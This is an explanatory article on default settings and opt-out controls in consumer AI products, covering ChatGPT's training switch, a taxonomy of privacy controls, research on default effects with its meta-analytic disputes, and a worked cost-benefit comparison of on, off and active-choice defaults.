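# Default settings and opt-out controls in consumer AI products

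## What defaults and opt-outs are, and where they sit in an AI product

A default is the state a setting is in if the user does nothing. Consumer AI products, such as chatbots, voice assistants in speakers and AI features in word processors, have dozens of defaults. Separate defaults determine whether the company may train its models on a person's conversations, and whether the assistant remembers those conversations, listens for a wake word, or may send an email before the user has approved it. "Opt-out" can mean either an arrangement in which something is on unless the user turns it off, or the control that turns it off.

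The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), treat defaults as part of "online choice architecture". The term refers to how a firm presents information and structures choices on a screen. Their paper *Harmful design in digital markets* lists the tendency to stick with the default among the biases that affect all consumers, and warns firms against exploiting it. The regulators do not regard defaults as harmful in themselves, and one of their examples of good design is a default security setting that helps people avoid computer viruses.

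### A chatbot's training setting

ChatGPT has a switch named "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may use the person's conversations to train its models. According to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the switch is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. This is an opt-out arrangement, because the conversations of someone who never opens the settings may be used for training. To opt out on the web, a signed-in user opens the account menu, selects Settings, then Data controls, then the switch, turns it off and presses Done. This doesn't delete the chat history. The change applies only to new conversations. In *What if I want to keep my history on*, OpenAI promises to keep those out of training but doesn't promise the same for old ones.

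An opt-in arrangement leaves something off unless the user turns it on. For example, OpenAI does not train on what business customers put into ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API (which developers use to connect their own software to the models) unless the organisation chooses to share data. OpenAI therefore applies opposite defaults to much the same kind of text, depending on the type of account.

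An active choice has no preselected option, and the user must answer before continuing. For example, OpenAI could show two equally plain buttons at sign-up, one allowing training on the user's data and one refusing it, with no way to skip the screen. Doing nothing would still have a consequence, because anyone who didn't answer would get no account, but the company could not treat silence as agreement.

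Writers often confuse "opt-in" and "opt-out", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. OpenAI has described organisations as "opted out of data-sharing by default", but their data isn't shared until they turn sharing on, so this is an opt-in. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of six US developers' privacy policies, describes a change at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, as a move from opt-in to opt-out, but a footnote states the reverse. The main text is correct, because Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had agreed until September 2025, and afterwards trained on them unless the user objected. When a policy or a vendor's claim is unclear, it is safest to ignore the label and check what happens if a user never changes the setting.

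Friction is the clicks, searching, reading and time needed to change a setting. It can vary a great deal while the default stays the same. Until 2024, ChatGPT users who wanted to opt out of training but keep their chat history had to file a request on OpenAI's privacy portal. According to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*, the company documented this option but did not promote it. OpenAI then moved the switch into the settings menu. Training stayed on by default, but users could now opt out in seconds.

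Finding a privacy control can take more effort than using it. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026), an audit of Google Home, Alexa and Siri, found a clear entry point to the privacy settings on each device. But the "Improve Siri & Dictation" switch was under Analytics & Improvements in the Privacy & Security settings, outside the assistant's own menu. The audit's measure of discoverability covered only whether a top-level entry point was visible, so a product could score well even if the switch that mattered was buried. Privacy policies can also be hard to follow. King and colleagues had to read six documents to establish what OpenAI does with chats, and found this difficult even as researchers. The ICO and CMA use the word "sludge" for friction that makes a choice unduly difficult.

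### Who sets a default

The provider sets the default in most cases. King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default, while typically excluding business customers' data. The evidence for Amazon is thinner because its written policies do not mention the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat interface. A provider can also reverse a default on a product people already use, as Anthropic did in 2025.

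A provider's design decision can matter even if it moves only one or two per cent of users from one setting to the other. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so one per cent is 12 million people. The number is slightly lower for the training switch, since some of those users presumably have business accounts, where training is already off.

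The maker of the phone or browser often sets defaults before the provider does, by deciding which apps come pre-installed and which one opens when the user taps a link. The CMA's *Online choice architecture discussion paper* (2022) says the authority examined pre-installed and default browsers and apps when it studied the mobile market, and that the European Commission used behavioural evidence about defaults in its competition case against Google over Android. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) notes that from 2027 California will require every browser to include a preference signal, an automatic message that tells each website the user's privacy choice.

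At work, an administrator often chooses the settings. Businesses that use OpenAI's products can turn on data sharing for a single project or the whole organisation, and managed ChatGPT workspaces can have their own rules on retention and memory. OpenAI warns that workspace controls, or a parent's or guardian's settings, may limit whether a user can change the training setting. A setting that an employee cannot change is not really a default for that employee.

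Lawmakers also set defaults, sometimes for a whole class of products. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires companies to build data protection into their processing "as a default setting". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, interprets this duty in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*. It says the duty covers the whole life of the processing, including systems built before the GDPR existed, so a provider cannot justify a default by saying it is old. Legislatures can also replace a default with a required choice. The *Online choice architecture discussion paper* describes laws in Vermont and California that aim to give consumers an upfront choice between a subscription and a fixed term, so that nobody's contract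 renews without their having chosen it.

Courts get involved when someone challenges a company's default. In *Nichols v. Noom*, a class action in a US federal court, users of a weight-loss app sued over automatic renewal by default and the difficulty of canceling. The law can also override a user's own setting. Kochar and colleagues give the example of deleted chats, which OpenAI may keep beyond its normal deletion period if legally required.

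These layers apply together. An employee who uses a chatbot in a browser on a company laptop is subject to the defaults of the provider, the browser maker and the administrator, all within limits set by law. Anyone who wants a default changed has to find the party that can change it, because complaining to the provider achieves little if an administrator has locked the setting.

### Listing a product's settings

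An auditor needs to know what a product's settings are before judging its defaults, and companies seldom keep them in one place. ChatGPT has several controls over training. "Improve the model for everyone" is separate from the control for sharing data from voice mode and from "Include environments", which covers extra context from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Memory and ad personalisation also have their own controls.

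Kochar and colleagues offer the fullest method so far for drawing up such a list. They took the ten largest technology companies from three 2026 rankings and the ten most valuable AI companies from a Forbes list, then added xAI and DeepSeek because their chatbots were among the most used in the United States. Four of these 22 companies, including the chipmaker TSMC, had no AI assistant or agent for the general public, which left 30 products from 18 companies. In October 2026 the researchers gathered each product's privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation. A language model retrieved candidate pages, a second automated step checked them, and the researchers reviewed every page by hand. From these documents they listed every control that let a user, administrator or developer stop or limit a data practice or something the AI does.

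The list came to 788 settings and actions, including steps that have no switch, such as deleting a chat or writing to the company. The researchers sorted them into 32 types and compared these with a taxonomy they had drafted from privacy law and earlier research. The comparison led them to treat human review, meaning employees or contractors reading people's chats, as a separate matter, which they had not thought to do until they saw companies offering controls for it. The finished taxonomy has five categories, which follow the order in which an AI system performs a task.

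*Presence* is whether AI may be in the user's software at all. The typical setting turns an AI feature or assistant on or off. Kochar and colleagues distinguish adding an assistant from letting it run, since a person may want one available on a laptop but not active in the background.

*Collection* is about what the product takes in and keeps. The familiar setting is a temporary or incognito chat, though several products still hold such chats for a day or more. Collection can cover more than the text a user submits. Kochar and colleagues built several prototypes to test their taxonomy, including a writing assistant whose user is polishing an email to a manager about a raise. The user deletes a sentence about the cost of medical treatment and pauses for 42 seconds over the line about salary. The user chose to share only the finished draft, and the taxonomy gives the deleted sentence and the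 pause a separate control.

*Secondary use* covers what the company does with the data beyond the task, such as training models, selling data, targeting advertisements or letting staff read chats. ChatGPT's training switch belongs here. People easily confuse this category with presence, because "opting out of AI" can mean either, but turning off training leaves the AI feature in place. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, separates the two, noting that someone may find an AI feature useful and still not want their work in that app used to train a model.

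*Persistence* is about whether an agent, an AI system that acts for the user, remains active after finishing its task. The clearest example is a setting that pauses or deletes scheduled tasks. The category also covers an agent that expands beyond its original scope. Another prototype is a productivity assistant that the user allowed to open files and search the web at sign-up. Six months later, an update adds tools for sending email and tracking behaviour. Unless something checks what the user originally agreed to, the assistant can use both as soon as the update ships. An auditor therefore has to redo an inventory of settings after major updates.

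*Autonomy* covers which decisions the agent may make alone. Agents are usually set to ask for approval before they act, though approval modes differ between products. A traveller might let an agent search for flights freely but require it to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

For each type of control, the table gives the number of products in which Kochar and colleagues found at least one documented control. The totals vary because some types do not apply to every product. For example, a switch that removes the AI would make little sense in a standalone chatbot.

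| Control | Category | Products that document it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn an AI feature or assistant on or off | Presence | 18 of 22 |
| Keep no copy of what the user submits | Collection | 19 of 30 |
| Opt out of model training | Secondary use | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | Secondary use | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | Secondary use | 7 of 29 |
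| Opt out of human review | Secondary use | 6 of 30 |
| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | Persistence | 14 of 25 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | Autonomy | 19 of 28 |

Controls are weakest for secondary use of data. A training opt-out is available in 62 per cent of the products to which it applies, but under half offer an opt-out from sale or sharing for advertising, and only a fifth let users keep human reviewers away from their chats. Most of these products have no documented control that assures users nobody at the company will read their conversations, though someone who has turned off training may well assume this.

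The sample is too small for fine rankings. With 29 products, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the share with a training opt-out runs from about 44 to 77 per cent, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for advertising. The products are also not independent, since Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI supply twelve of the 30. Several, such as the Claude API and Databricks Agent Bricks, are tools for developers and businesses, so the shares do not describe consumer products alone. Still, the gap between 18 of 29 for training and 6 of 30 for human review is wide enough to take seriously.

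A longer list of controls also does not mean better protection. Databricks Agent Bricks had the most, with 51, ChatGPT had 48, and DeepSeek had the fewest, with nine. A company that uses people's data in more ways has more uses to offer controls for. Similarly, a product may lack a training opt-out because the company trains on all user data or because it trains on none. The count does not distinguish between these cases or show how much a given control achieves. Of the 788 entries, 200 fall outside the taxonomy, and 73 of those are ways to delete data, which address past processing but do not prevent more of it.

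The most practically important finding is that only 40 per cent of the settings and actions had a documented default state. Among opt-outs that require sending the company a request, the share was 19 per cent. A user can therefore learn from a help page that a control exists and still not know whether it is on. An auditor can find out by opening a new account and recording the state of every setting before changing any of them. King and colleagues did something similar when they created a fresh account with each chatbot to collect the policies it linked to. For each setting, the record should contain the state in a new account, the path to the control, who else can change or lock it, and any exceptions. Exceptions are easy to overlook. For example, a ChatGPT user who has turned training off may still give OpenAI an entire conversation for training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an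 answer.

Kochar and colleagues also take a position on what the defaults in the five categories should be. They start from data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and use only the data a task requires, and would keep every secondary use off until the user turns it on. A reader who disagrees can still use the categories to organise an inventory of settings, because what a setting controls is a separate question from whether it should be on by default.

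The audit counted the controls that companies document but did not test whether they work, so a switch that had no effect would count the same as one that worked. The researchers may also have missed controls documented behind a login or in a business contract, and their automated retrieval may have missed relevant pages. They read everything from the United States, so they may not have seen settings that companies offer only elsewhere. An auditor in Europe would need to repeat the audit from there before relying on a finding that a control is absent.

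## Estimating how many people a default will move

Most of the evidence on how defaults affect people's choices comes from outside technology, in areas such as pension plans, organ donor registers, insurance and charity. Researchers in these fields offer some people an opt-in version of a choice and others an opt-out version, and call the gap in uptake the default effect. The gap is usually large, but it varies so much that the average is a poor forecast for any single product.

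### The founding studies

The best-known field result comes from Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's 2001 study of new employees' participation in a US retirement savings plan. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 86 per cent took part when the employer enrolled them automatically and let them leave, against 50 per cent when they had to sign up, a gap of 36 percentage points. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) says the same study found employees were "50% more likely" to participate, but a rise from 50 to 86 per cent is an increase of 72 per cent. Summaries of default effects are often this loose, so it helps to have the two underlying percentages.

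In a 2003 online experiment on organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor. When donating was the default, 82 per cent chose it, and when not donating was the default, 42 per cent did. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 per cent of them agreed to donate. This was close to the rate in the opt-out group, so nearly the whole gap came from the opt-in default, which left many willing people unregistered. Without the third group, Johnson and Goldstein could have measured the 40-point gap but not determined which default caused it.

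Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in those that presume consent than in those that ask for it (described in Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021, *The effectiveness of nudging*). This comparison is weaker than the experiment because the countries differ in many ways besides their defaults. It also counts people as donors if they never objected, even if they have never thought about the matter.

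Researchers dispute whether presumed consent leads to more transplants. *The Nudge Effect of Default Option Settings* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites a cross-country study by Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay as evidence that opt-out countries have higher donation rates. White and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Parsons in which a donation default did not increase donation. Both findings are compatible with a large effect on registration, because the default does not change other things a transplant requires, such as a death in circumstances that allow donation, a hospital able to recover the organ and, in many countries, a family that agrees.

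*Defaults and effortful tasks* (Behlen, Himmler and Jäckle, 2023) provides a cleaner test of whether people follow through after a default signs them up. It reports two field experiments at a German university where students normally have to sign up for each exam. In both, the university signed students up automatically and let them withdraw. Signing first-semester business students up for all their recommended exams raised sign-ups by 0.27 exams per student, but the difference had disappeared by exam day. Signing students up for a single statistics exam raised sign-ups by five percentage points, and that gain lasted, but across the whole sample it did not increase the number who sat or passed the exam. Pass rates did rise by 11 to 12 percentage points among business students who had earlier answered an unrelated university survey. The researchers had not planned that subgroup analysis, so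 the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The same distinction applies to AI products. If a provider turns on a writing assistant by default, the number of accounts with the assistant enabled will jump, but that number is a poor measure of how many people use it. A training setting is more like the retirement plan, because once it is on, the company receives data without the user doing anything further.

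### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues take three explanations of why defaults affect choices from earlier research by Isaac Dinner and others. The first is effort, because keeping the preselected option takes less work than evaluating the alternatives and switching. The second is implied endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. The third is that the default becomes a reference point. People feel they already have the preselected option and judge the alternatives by what they would give up, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

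Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one and holding the others fixed. Researchers can test endorsement by keeping the screen the same and changing who appears to have set the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work by David Tannenbaum and others in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them. Behlen and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which defaults were more effective when the person choosing and the person setting the default had aligned interests. Researchers can test the reference point by calling an arbitrary option the "status quo" and changing nothing else. In one such study, the label made a policy more attractive. Researchers can test effort by changing the number of steps needed to switch, or by measuring how long people take.

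Few of the existing studies did any of this, so Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to infer the mechanisms afterwards. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Studies with stronger implied endorsement had larger effects, by 0.32 standard deviations for each point on a scale from 0 to 2. The effect was also larger, by 0.31, where the default looked like the status quo, while effort made no detectable difference.

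Friction may still matter despite this result. The coders' ratings agreed only moderately for effort and endorsement, and the researchers point out that the studies in their sample hardly varied how difficult it was to switch. Outside the laboratory, that difficulty varies a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. No study in the sample included such a contrast, so the analysis could not have detected its effect. A provider therefore cannot use the result to defend a training opt-out that is hard to find.

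The mechanisms also lead to different predictions about the same AI setting. If people leave training turned on because the switch is hard to find, moving it to the first page of the settings should lower the share who stay in. If they leave it on because they assume the company chose sensibly, moving the switch will have little effect, but a news story about misuse of chats could lead many of them to opt out.

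### The average effect, and how much of it to believe

In a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, Jachimowicz and colleagues searched for every study up to May 2017 that compared an opt-in with an opt-out version of the same choice. They found 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, 41,952 of them from a single dataset. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so researchers can compare a donation in dollars with a yes-or-no answer. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the opt-out version raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

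The results behind this average vary widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a statistically significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake of the option it was meant to promote. Sampling error accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation. The rest reflects real differences between studies, and the researchers could explain little of it. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. Whether a study took place online, in the field or in the United States made no detectable difference.

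Two later meta-analyses found similar averages. Mertens and colleagues studied nudges of all kinds, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option available. They found an average effect of d = 0.62 for defaults, among the largest of the techniques they examined. Zhao and colleagues extended the search to the end of 2020, added Chinese databases, and obtained 0.59 from 92 studies. All three teams drew on much of the same literature and would have inherited any bias in it, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be.

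Journals prefer positive results, which is an obvious source of bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data of Mertens and colleagues with a method that averages over several models of how unsuccessful studies go missing. The average effect for all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Defaults belong to a group called "structure" nudges, which also includes changes to the effort an option requires, the range of options and their consequences. The estimate for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, it was 0.23. The data for the group fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one.

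Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) objected to this reanalysis in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, because it averaged such different studies. The largest "food nudge" in the dataset, at d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta and found that customers ate more. The critics also suggested that the bias could make the effects of defaults look smaller than they are, because researchers may not bother to test or publish an effect that everyone already expects. Jachimowicz and colleagues' check for missing studies suggested that large effects were underreported, and adjusting for this raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution, however, because such checks are unreliable when results vary so widely.

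The other objection is that the correction assumes true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, whereas the corrected models imply almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. Because the models centre the curve near zero, they imply a large number of negative results that nobody published. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did very little and a few did a great deal. Among effects in the intended direction, the implied average is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. That is useful evidence that some nudges work, but it doesn't forecast the effect of a new default, because a designer can't know in advance that it will be one of the successes.

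The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues write that in hindsight they would have titled their paper "No Overall Evidence", and they accept that some nudges may be effective. They still estimate that only 21.5 per cent of the nudge effects in academic studies exceed 0.3 after correction. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covers a much broader set of programmes, including financial incentives, and reports an average effect that is also small, at 0.063 after correction across 269 meta-analyses.

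None of these corrections is specific to defaults, and the case for defaults is stronger than the case for nudges in general. The early results were large, many other studies have found the effect, and some people will do nothing whatever the setting. Still, an average of 0.68 is probably too high for planning, and it is safer to treat it as the optimistic end of a range that starts not far above zero.

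### Time, culture and prior preferences

White and colleagues suspected that defaults work mainly on people in a hurry. They gave participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity, with either donating (opt-out) or keeping the money (opt-in) preselected. Some had two seconds to answer and others had as long as they liked. In the largest experiment, with 637 people, the default made no significant difference when time was unlimited, with 66 per cent donating under opt-out and 64 per cent under opt-in. Pooling all their data, including pilot studies, the researchers estimated that when time was short, 78 per cent donated under opt-out and 33 per cent under opt-in, a gap of 45 points. Without a time limit, the gap was ten points, with 61 per cent donating under opt-out and 51 per cent under opt-in.

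Some participants may have failed to click in the two seconds before the page moved on. The gap was wider among people who did not know about the limit, which fits this explanation, although participants did not report feeling unable to respond. The stakes were also tiny. The theory has trouble explaining retirement saving, where employees have weeks to decide and the default effect is still large. How people use their time probably matters more than how much they have. Participants with no time limit still had the question in front of them, whereas an employee can set the pension form aside.

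*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports instead that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or whether anyone tells them about the nudge. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of online privacy choices that fits this view, in which neither opt-in nor opt-out wording significantly changed the choices of privacy-conscious consumers. If so, a default for AI training would mostly move people without a firm opinion. The users who complain loudest about a change may be the least affected, since they will find the setting and change it.

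A default can also backfire when people have strong preferences. In a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine, 75 per cent agreed when they had to opt in and only 52 per cent when vaccination was the default. White and colleagues also list an experiment on consumer products in which the default backfired with sceptical shoppers. In both cases, people may have read the default as a sales tactic and corrected for it.

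Culture may matter too. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of defaults was 0.44 standard deviations weaker in Eastern samples than in Western ones, but they warn that the result is less robust because they had few Eastern studies. This evidence is too weak to justify a lower forecast for Japan or China, but a company should not assume that results from American users will hold there.

### From an effect size to a number of users

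An effect size in standard deviations is of little use to someone who wants to know how many accounts will change. For yes-or-no outcomes, Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated d with an arcsine transformation, which can be run in reverse. If *p* is the share who choose an option under opt-in and *q* the share who have it under opt-out, then

d = 2 × arcsin(√*q*) − 2 × arcsin(√*p*),

with angles in radians. The transformation stretches the two ends of the percentage scale, so the same d corresponds to fewer percentage points near 0 or 100 per cent than near the middle.

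Suppose that 30 per cent of users turn a feature on when it is off by default. The square root of 0.30 is 0.548, and twice its arcsine is 1.16. Adding 0.68 gives 1.84. Halving that, taking the sine and squaring the result gives 0.63, so about 63 per cent would have the feature on if it were on by default. Starting from 5 per cent, the same steps give about 29 per cent. The gains, 33 and 24 percentage points, fall on either side of the 27-point average in the yes-or-no studies. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates.

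| Effect size | Source of the estimate | 30% under opt-in becomes | 5% under opt-in becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Jachimowicz and colleagues, upper end of interval | 70% | 36% |
| 0.68 | Jachimowicz and colleagues, average | 63% | 29% |
| 0.53 | Jachimowicz and colleagues, lower end of interval | 56% | 22% |
| 0.23 | Maier and colleagues, structure nudges, most precise results only | 41% | 11% |
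| 0.12 | Maier and colleagues, structure nudges | 36% | 8% |

This table understates the uncertainty. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average effect, while a prediction interval shows how far a new case may fall from that average. Mertens and colleagues give a prediction interval of −0.48 to 1.39 for nudges of all kinds. If uptake starts at 30 per cent, that corresponds to uptake of between 11 and 91 per cent after the nudge.

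Another problem with applying the formula to AI settings is that people in most of the experiments saw the choice. They read a sentence about donating or buying, with one answer preselected. A user who never opens a chatbot's data controls has not seen any choice. If training is on by default and 95 per cent of users leave it on, subtracting 0.68 implies that 71 per cent would have it on under an off default. More than two thirds of users would then have to go into a menu and volunteer their conversations, which is hard to believe. For a setting that few people ever see, the default may determine almost every user's setting, and the published average will be too low.

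An estimate of a default's effect can be too high when the choice appears on screen at sign-up in plain words, with two equal buttons and no hurry. Results from White and colleagues suggest that preselecting an answer may then move only a few people. Experiments on cookie banners and preset search engines are closer to AI settings than studies of pension plans are, but their stakes also differ.

The formula is therefore best for a first estimate, before anyone has data. A provider can get a much better estimate by randomly assigning new accounts to each default and counting the settings some months later. Adding an active-choice group, like the one in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, would show which default leaves more people with a setting they would not have picked. An outside auditor can't run this test but can ask whether the company has run it and what share of users has each setting.

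### When a company works against the default

In nearly all these experiments, nobody tried to talk participants out of the default. Lauren Willis, a US law professor, argued in a 2013 article, *When Nudges Fail*, that this makes the results misleading for consumer markets. A legislator may set a default to protect customers, but the company still designs the forms, trains the staff and decides when to raise the subject. If it earns more from the other setting, it will use that control to move people out of the default. Willis called such defaults "slippery".

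A company can use each of the three mechanisms against a protective default set by law. It can let customers leave the default with one tap and make staying tiresome by asking them again every week. It can recommend the other setting, which replaces the legislator's implied endorsement with its own. It can also describe the change as keeping something customers already have, so that the protective default feels like a loss.

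Willis's main test case was US bank overdrafts. If a customer pays by debit card without enough money in the account, the bank can decline the payment, normally at no charge, or cover it and charge a fee, often around $35. Many banks used to cover such payments automatically. In 2010 a Federal Reserve rule reversed the default and barred banks from charging these fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had opted in. Banks stood to lose a great deal of income if customers did nothing.

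In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, reported that under 10 per cent of new customers opted in at some of the large banks it studied, and over 40 per cent at others. These banks all had the same legal default, so the default alone cannot explain the difference. Their customers differed, and so did the way they sold the service. In 2020 the CFPB ordered TD Bank to repay about $97 million to some 1.4 million customers and to pay a $25 million penalty over the way it enrolled people.

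Even at the banks with the highest opt-in rates, most new customers stayed out, so the rule protected many people from the fees. It did least for those who overdrew often. They opted in at much higher rates than other customers, and the banks earned the most from them. Some may have wanted the service, since a declined payment for petrol or groceries can be worse than a fee. Opt-in rates alone don't distinguish those customers from the ones who misunderstood the offer or gave in to repeated requests.

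An AI provider would be in a similar position if a law required training to be off by default. It would want the data, and it could ask users to turn training on every time they opened the app, which few banks could do in 2010. A forecast based on neutral experiments would then overstate how many people leave training off. On most consumer chatbots today, training is on by default, which suits the provider. The company therefore has no reason to encourage people to change the setting, and users who want to opt out have to find it themselves.

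## Choosing whether a setting should be on, off or asked about

Predicting how many people will keep a default is not enough to decide what the default should be. Suppose an email provider adds an AI feature that summarises incoming messages. The provider can turn the feature on and let users opt out, leave it off and let them opt in, or require them to choose. It can also personalise the default, turning the feature on for some users and off for others based on what it knows about them. Or it can offer no choice, either by making the summaries a permanent part of the product or by leaving them out.

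### The case for each type of default

Cass Sunstein, a US law professor who co-wrote *Nudge*, argues in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (2012) that no arrangement is best everywhere. He weighs the time and attention people spend on decisions against the risk of errors, which leave them with a setting that does not suit them.

A single default for everyone saves people the time and effort of deciding. Sunstein prefers it where the subject is confusing or unfamiliar, people would rather not choose, and users do not differ in relevant ways. For example, few people could say how an app should encrypt their messages, and nearly everyone wants the same result, so there is little point in asking.

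Asking people to choose is better when they know the subject, want to decide and differ from one another. Answering also teaches them something about the options. Sunstein adds that the case for asking is stronger when whoever would set the default is ill-informed or untrustworthy. With AI providers, the concern is trust, because they know their products well but often profit from one of the answers.

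In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014), Sunstein argues that some people would rather leave a decision to someone else, and that forcing them to make it overrides that preference. He therefore suggests "simplified active choosing", in which the product asks the question but lets people take a default instead of answering. A "use recommended settings" button at sign-up works this way. It protects users only if the recommendation is honest, because a tired user will press it without reading further.

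An accurate personalised default spares people the effort of choosing and gives them what they would have chosen. Sunstein sees it as the best option in many areas, provided that the company is trustworthy and people can opt out. But it needs data about the user. For a privacy setting this is close to self-defeating, since the provider would have to profile people to find out whether they mind being profiled. The public may not want it either. Most people Sunstein surveyed for *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) preferred to choose for themselves rather than use "predictive shopping", which relies on data about their past choices.

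### What the decision depends on

The natural starting point is what users would pick if they understood the setting. A provider cannot learn this from users' current settings, because many users never chose them. Asking existing users is not much better. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, cites studies in which a default kept influencing people's choices after researchers removed it, so users may favour a setting partly because they are used to it. A better method is to test the defaults on new users and include a group who must choose without a default, as Johnson and Goldstein did for organ donation.

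The effect of asking people to choose is hard to predict. Johnson and Goldstein's active choosers answered much like the opt-out group, but in the studies Lemken reviewed, active choosers tended to answer more like people given the default the designer wanted to replace.

The default should not depend only on what most users prefer, because the minority may have much more at stake. If nine users in ten find a feature slightly convenient and the tenth loses a job over it, the feature should be off by default. Harm that users can undo counts for less. Someone who dislikes email summaries can turn them off the same day and lose very little, but changing a setting will not recover a confidential file that an assistant has sent to the wrong person.

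Some of the harm falls on people who are not users. An assistant that transcribes meetings records everyone in the room, including people who have never seen its settings. Opt-out rates don't measure the harm to them. Where such harm is serious, the user's consent is not enough, and it may be right to offer no choice. Sunstein points out that the law already makes some rules mandatory. Employees, for example, cannot opt out of the ban on racial discrimination.

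The last consideration is how much time and attention the questions take. Answering one takes a few seconds, but a product like ChatGPT has dozens of settings, and few people would answer that many questions carefully at sign-up. A provider should ask only about settings where users want different things and the wrong choice would have serious consequences.

### A worked example

A company can combine these considerations by estimating who will end up with the feature on under each arrangement, adding up their gains and losses, and subtracting the cost of asking. The figures below are invented. A product has a million users, of whom 40 per cent would each gain 10 units (dollars a year, for example) from a feature and 60 per cent would each lose 4.

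If the feature is on, all 400,000 people who want it gain 10 each, a total of 4 million. Only 5 per cent of those who mind turn it off, so the other 570,000 lose 4 each, a total of 2.28 million. The net gain is 1.72 million.

If the feature is off by default, 20 per cent of the people who want it turn it on. These 80,000 people gain a total of 0.8 million, and nobody loses anything.

If the provider asks everyone, each person loses 0.5 by having to answer, or half a million in total. Suppose 90 per cent of each group choose what suits them. Then 360,000 people gain a total of 3.6 million, and 60,000 who mind the feature accept it by mistake and lose a total of 0.24 million. After subtracting the half million lost by answering, the net gain is 2.86 million.

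The comparison can include a personalised default if we assume that the provider guesses correctly for 80 per cent of each group, and that users given the wrong setting change it at the same low rates as before. The table also shows the results if the loss rises from 4 to 6.

| Arrangement | Users with the feature on | Net gain if the loss is 4 | Net gain if the loss is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, with an opt-out | 970,000 | 1.72 million | 0.58 million |
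| Off, with an opt-in | 80,000 | 0.80 million | 0.80 million |
| Active choice | 420,000 | 2.86 million | 2.74 million |
| Personalised default | 450,000 | 2.90 million | 2.68 million |

With "on", the net gain is 4 million minus 570,000 times the loss per person, and with "off" it is always 0.8 million. "Off" is therefore better when the loss is more than 3.2 million divided by 570,000, or about 5.6 per person. Nobody can measure the harm exactly, but the provider only has to judge whether a person who minds the feature loses more than about 56 per cent of what a willing user gains.

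Asking produces the largest gain over a wide range, but only if people answer with some care. If the share choosing correctly fell from 90 per cent to below about 72 per cent, "on" would produce a larger gain than asking. If people answered at random, asking would yield only 0.3 million, less than leaving the feature off.

Harm to others can also change the ranking. Suppose each person who has the feature on harms other people by some amount. With the original loss of 4, "off" becomes better than "on" when that harm exceeds about 1, because "on" leaves the feature running for twelve times as many people. Above 10, the harm exceeds even a willing user's gain, and the provider should not offer the feature at all.

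### The objection from autonomy

With the original figures, "on" gives a higher total than "off", although 60 per cent of users would rather not have the feature. But 570,000 people bear a loss they never agreed to, which some critics think is wrong whatever the total.

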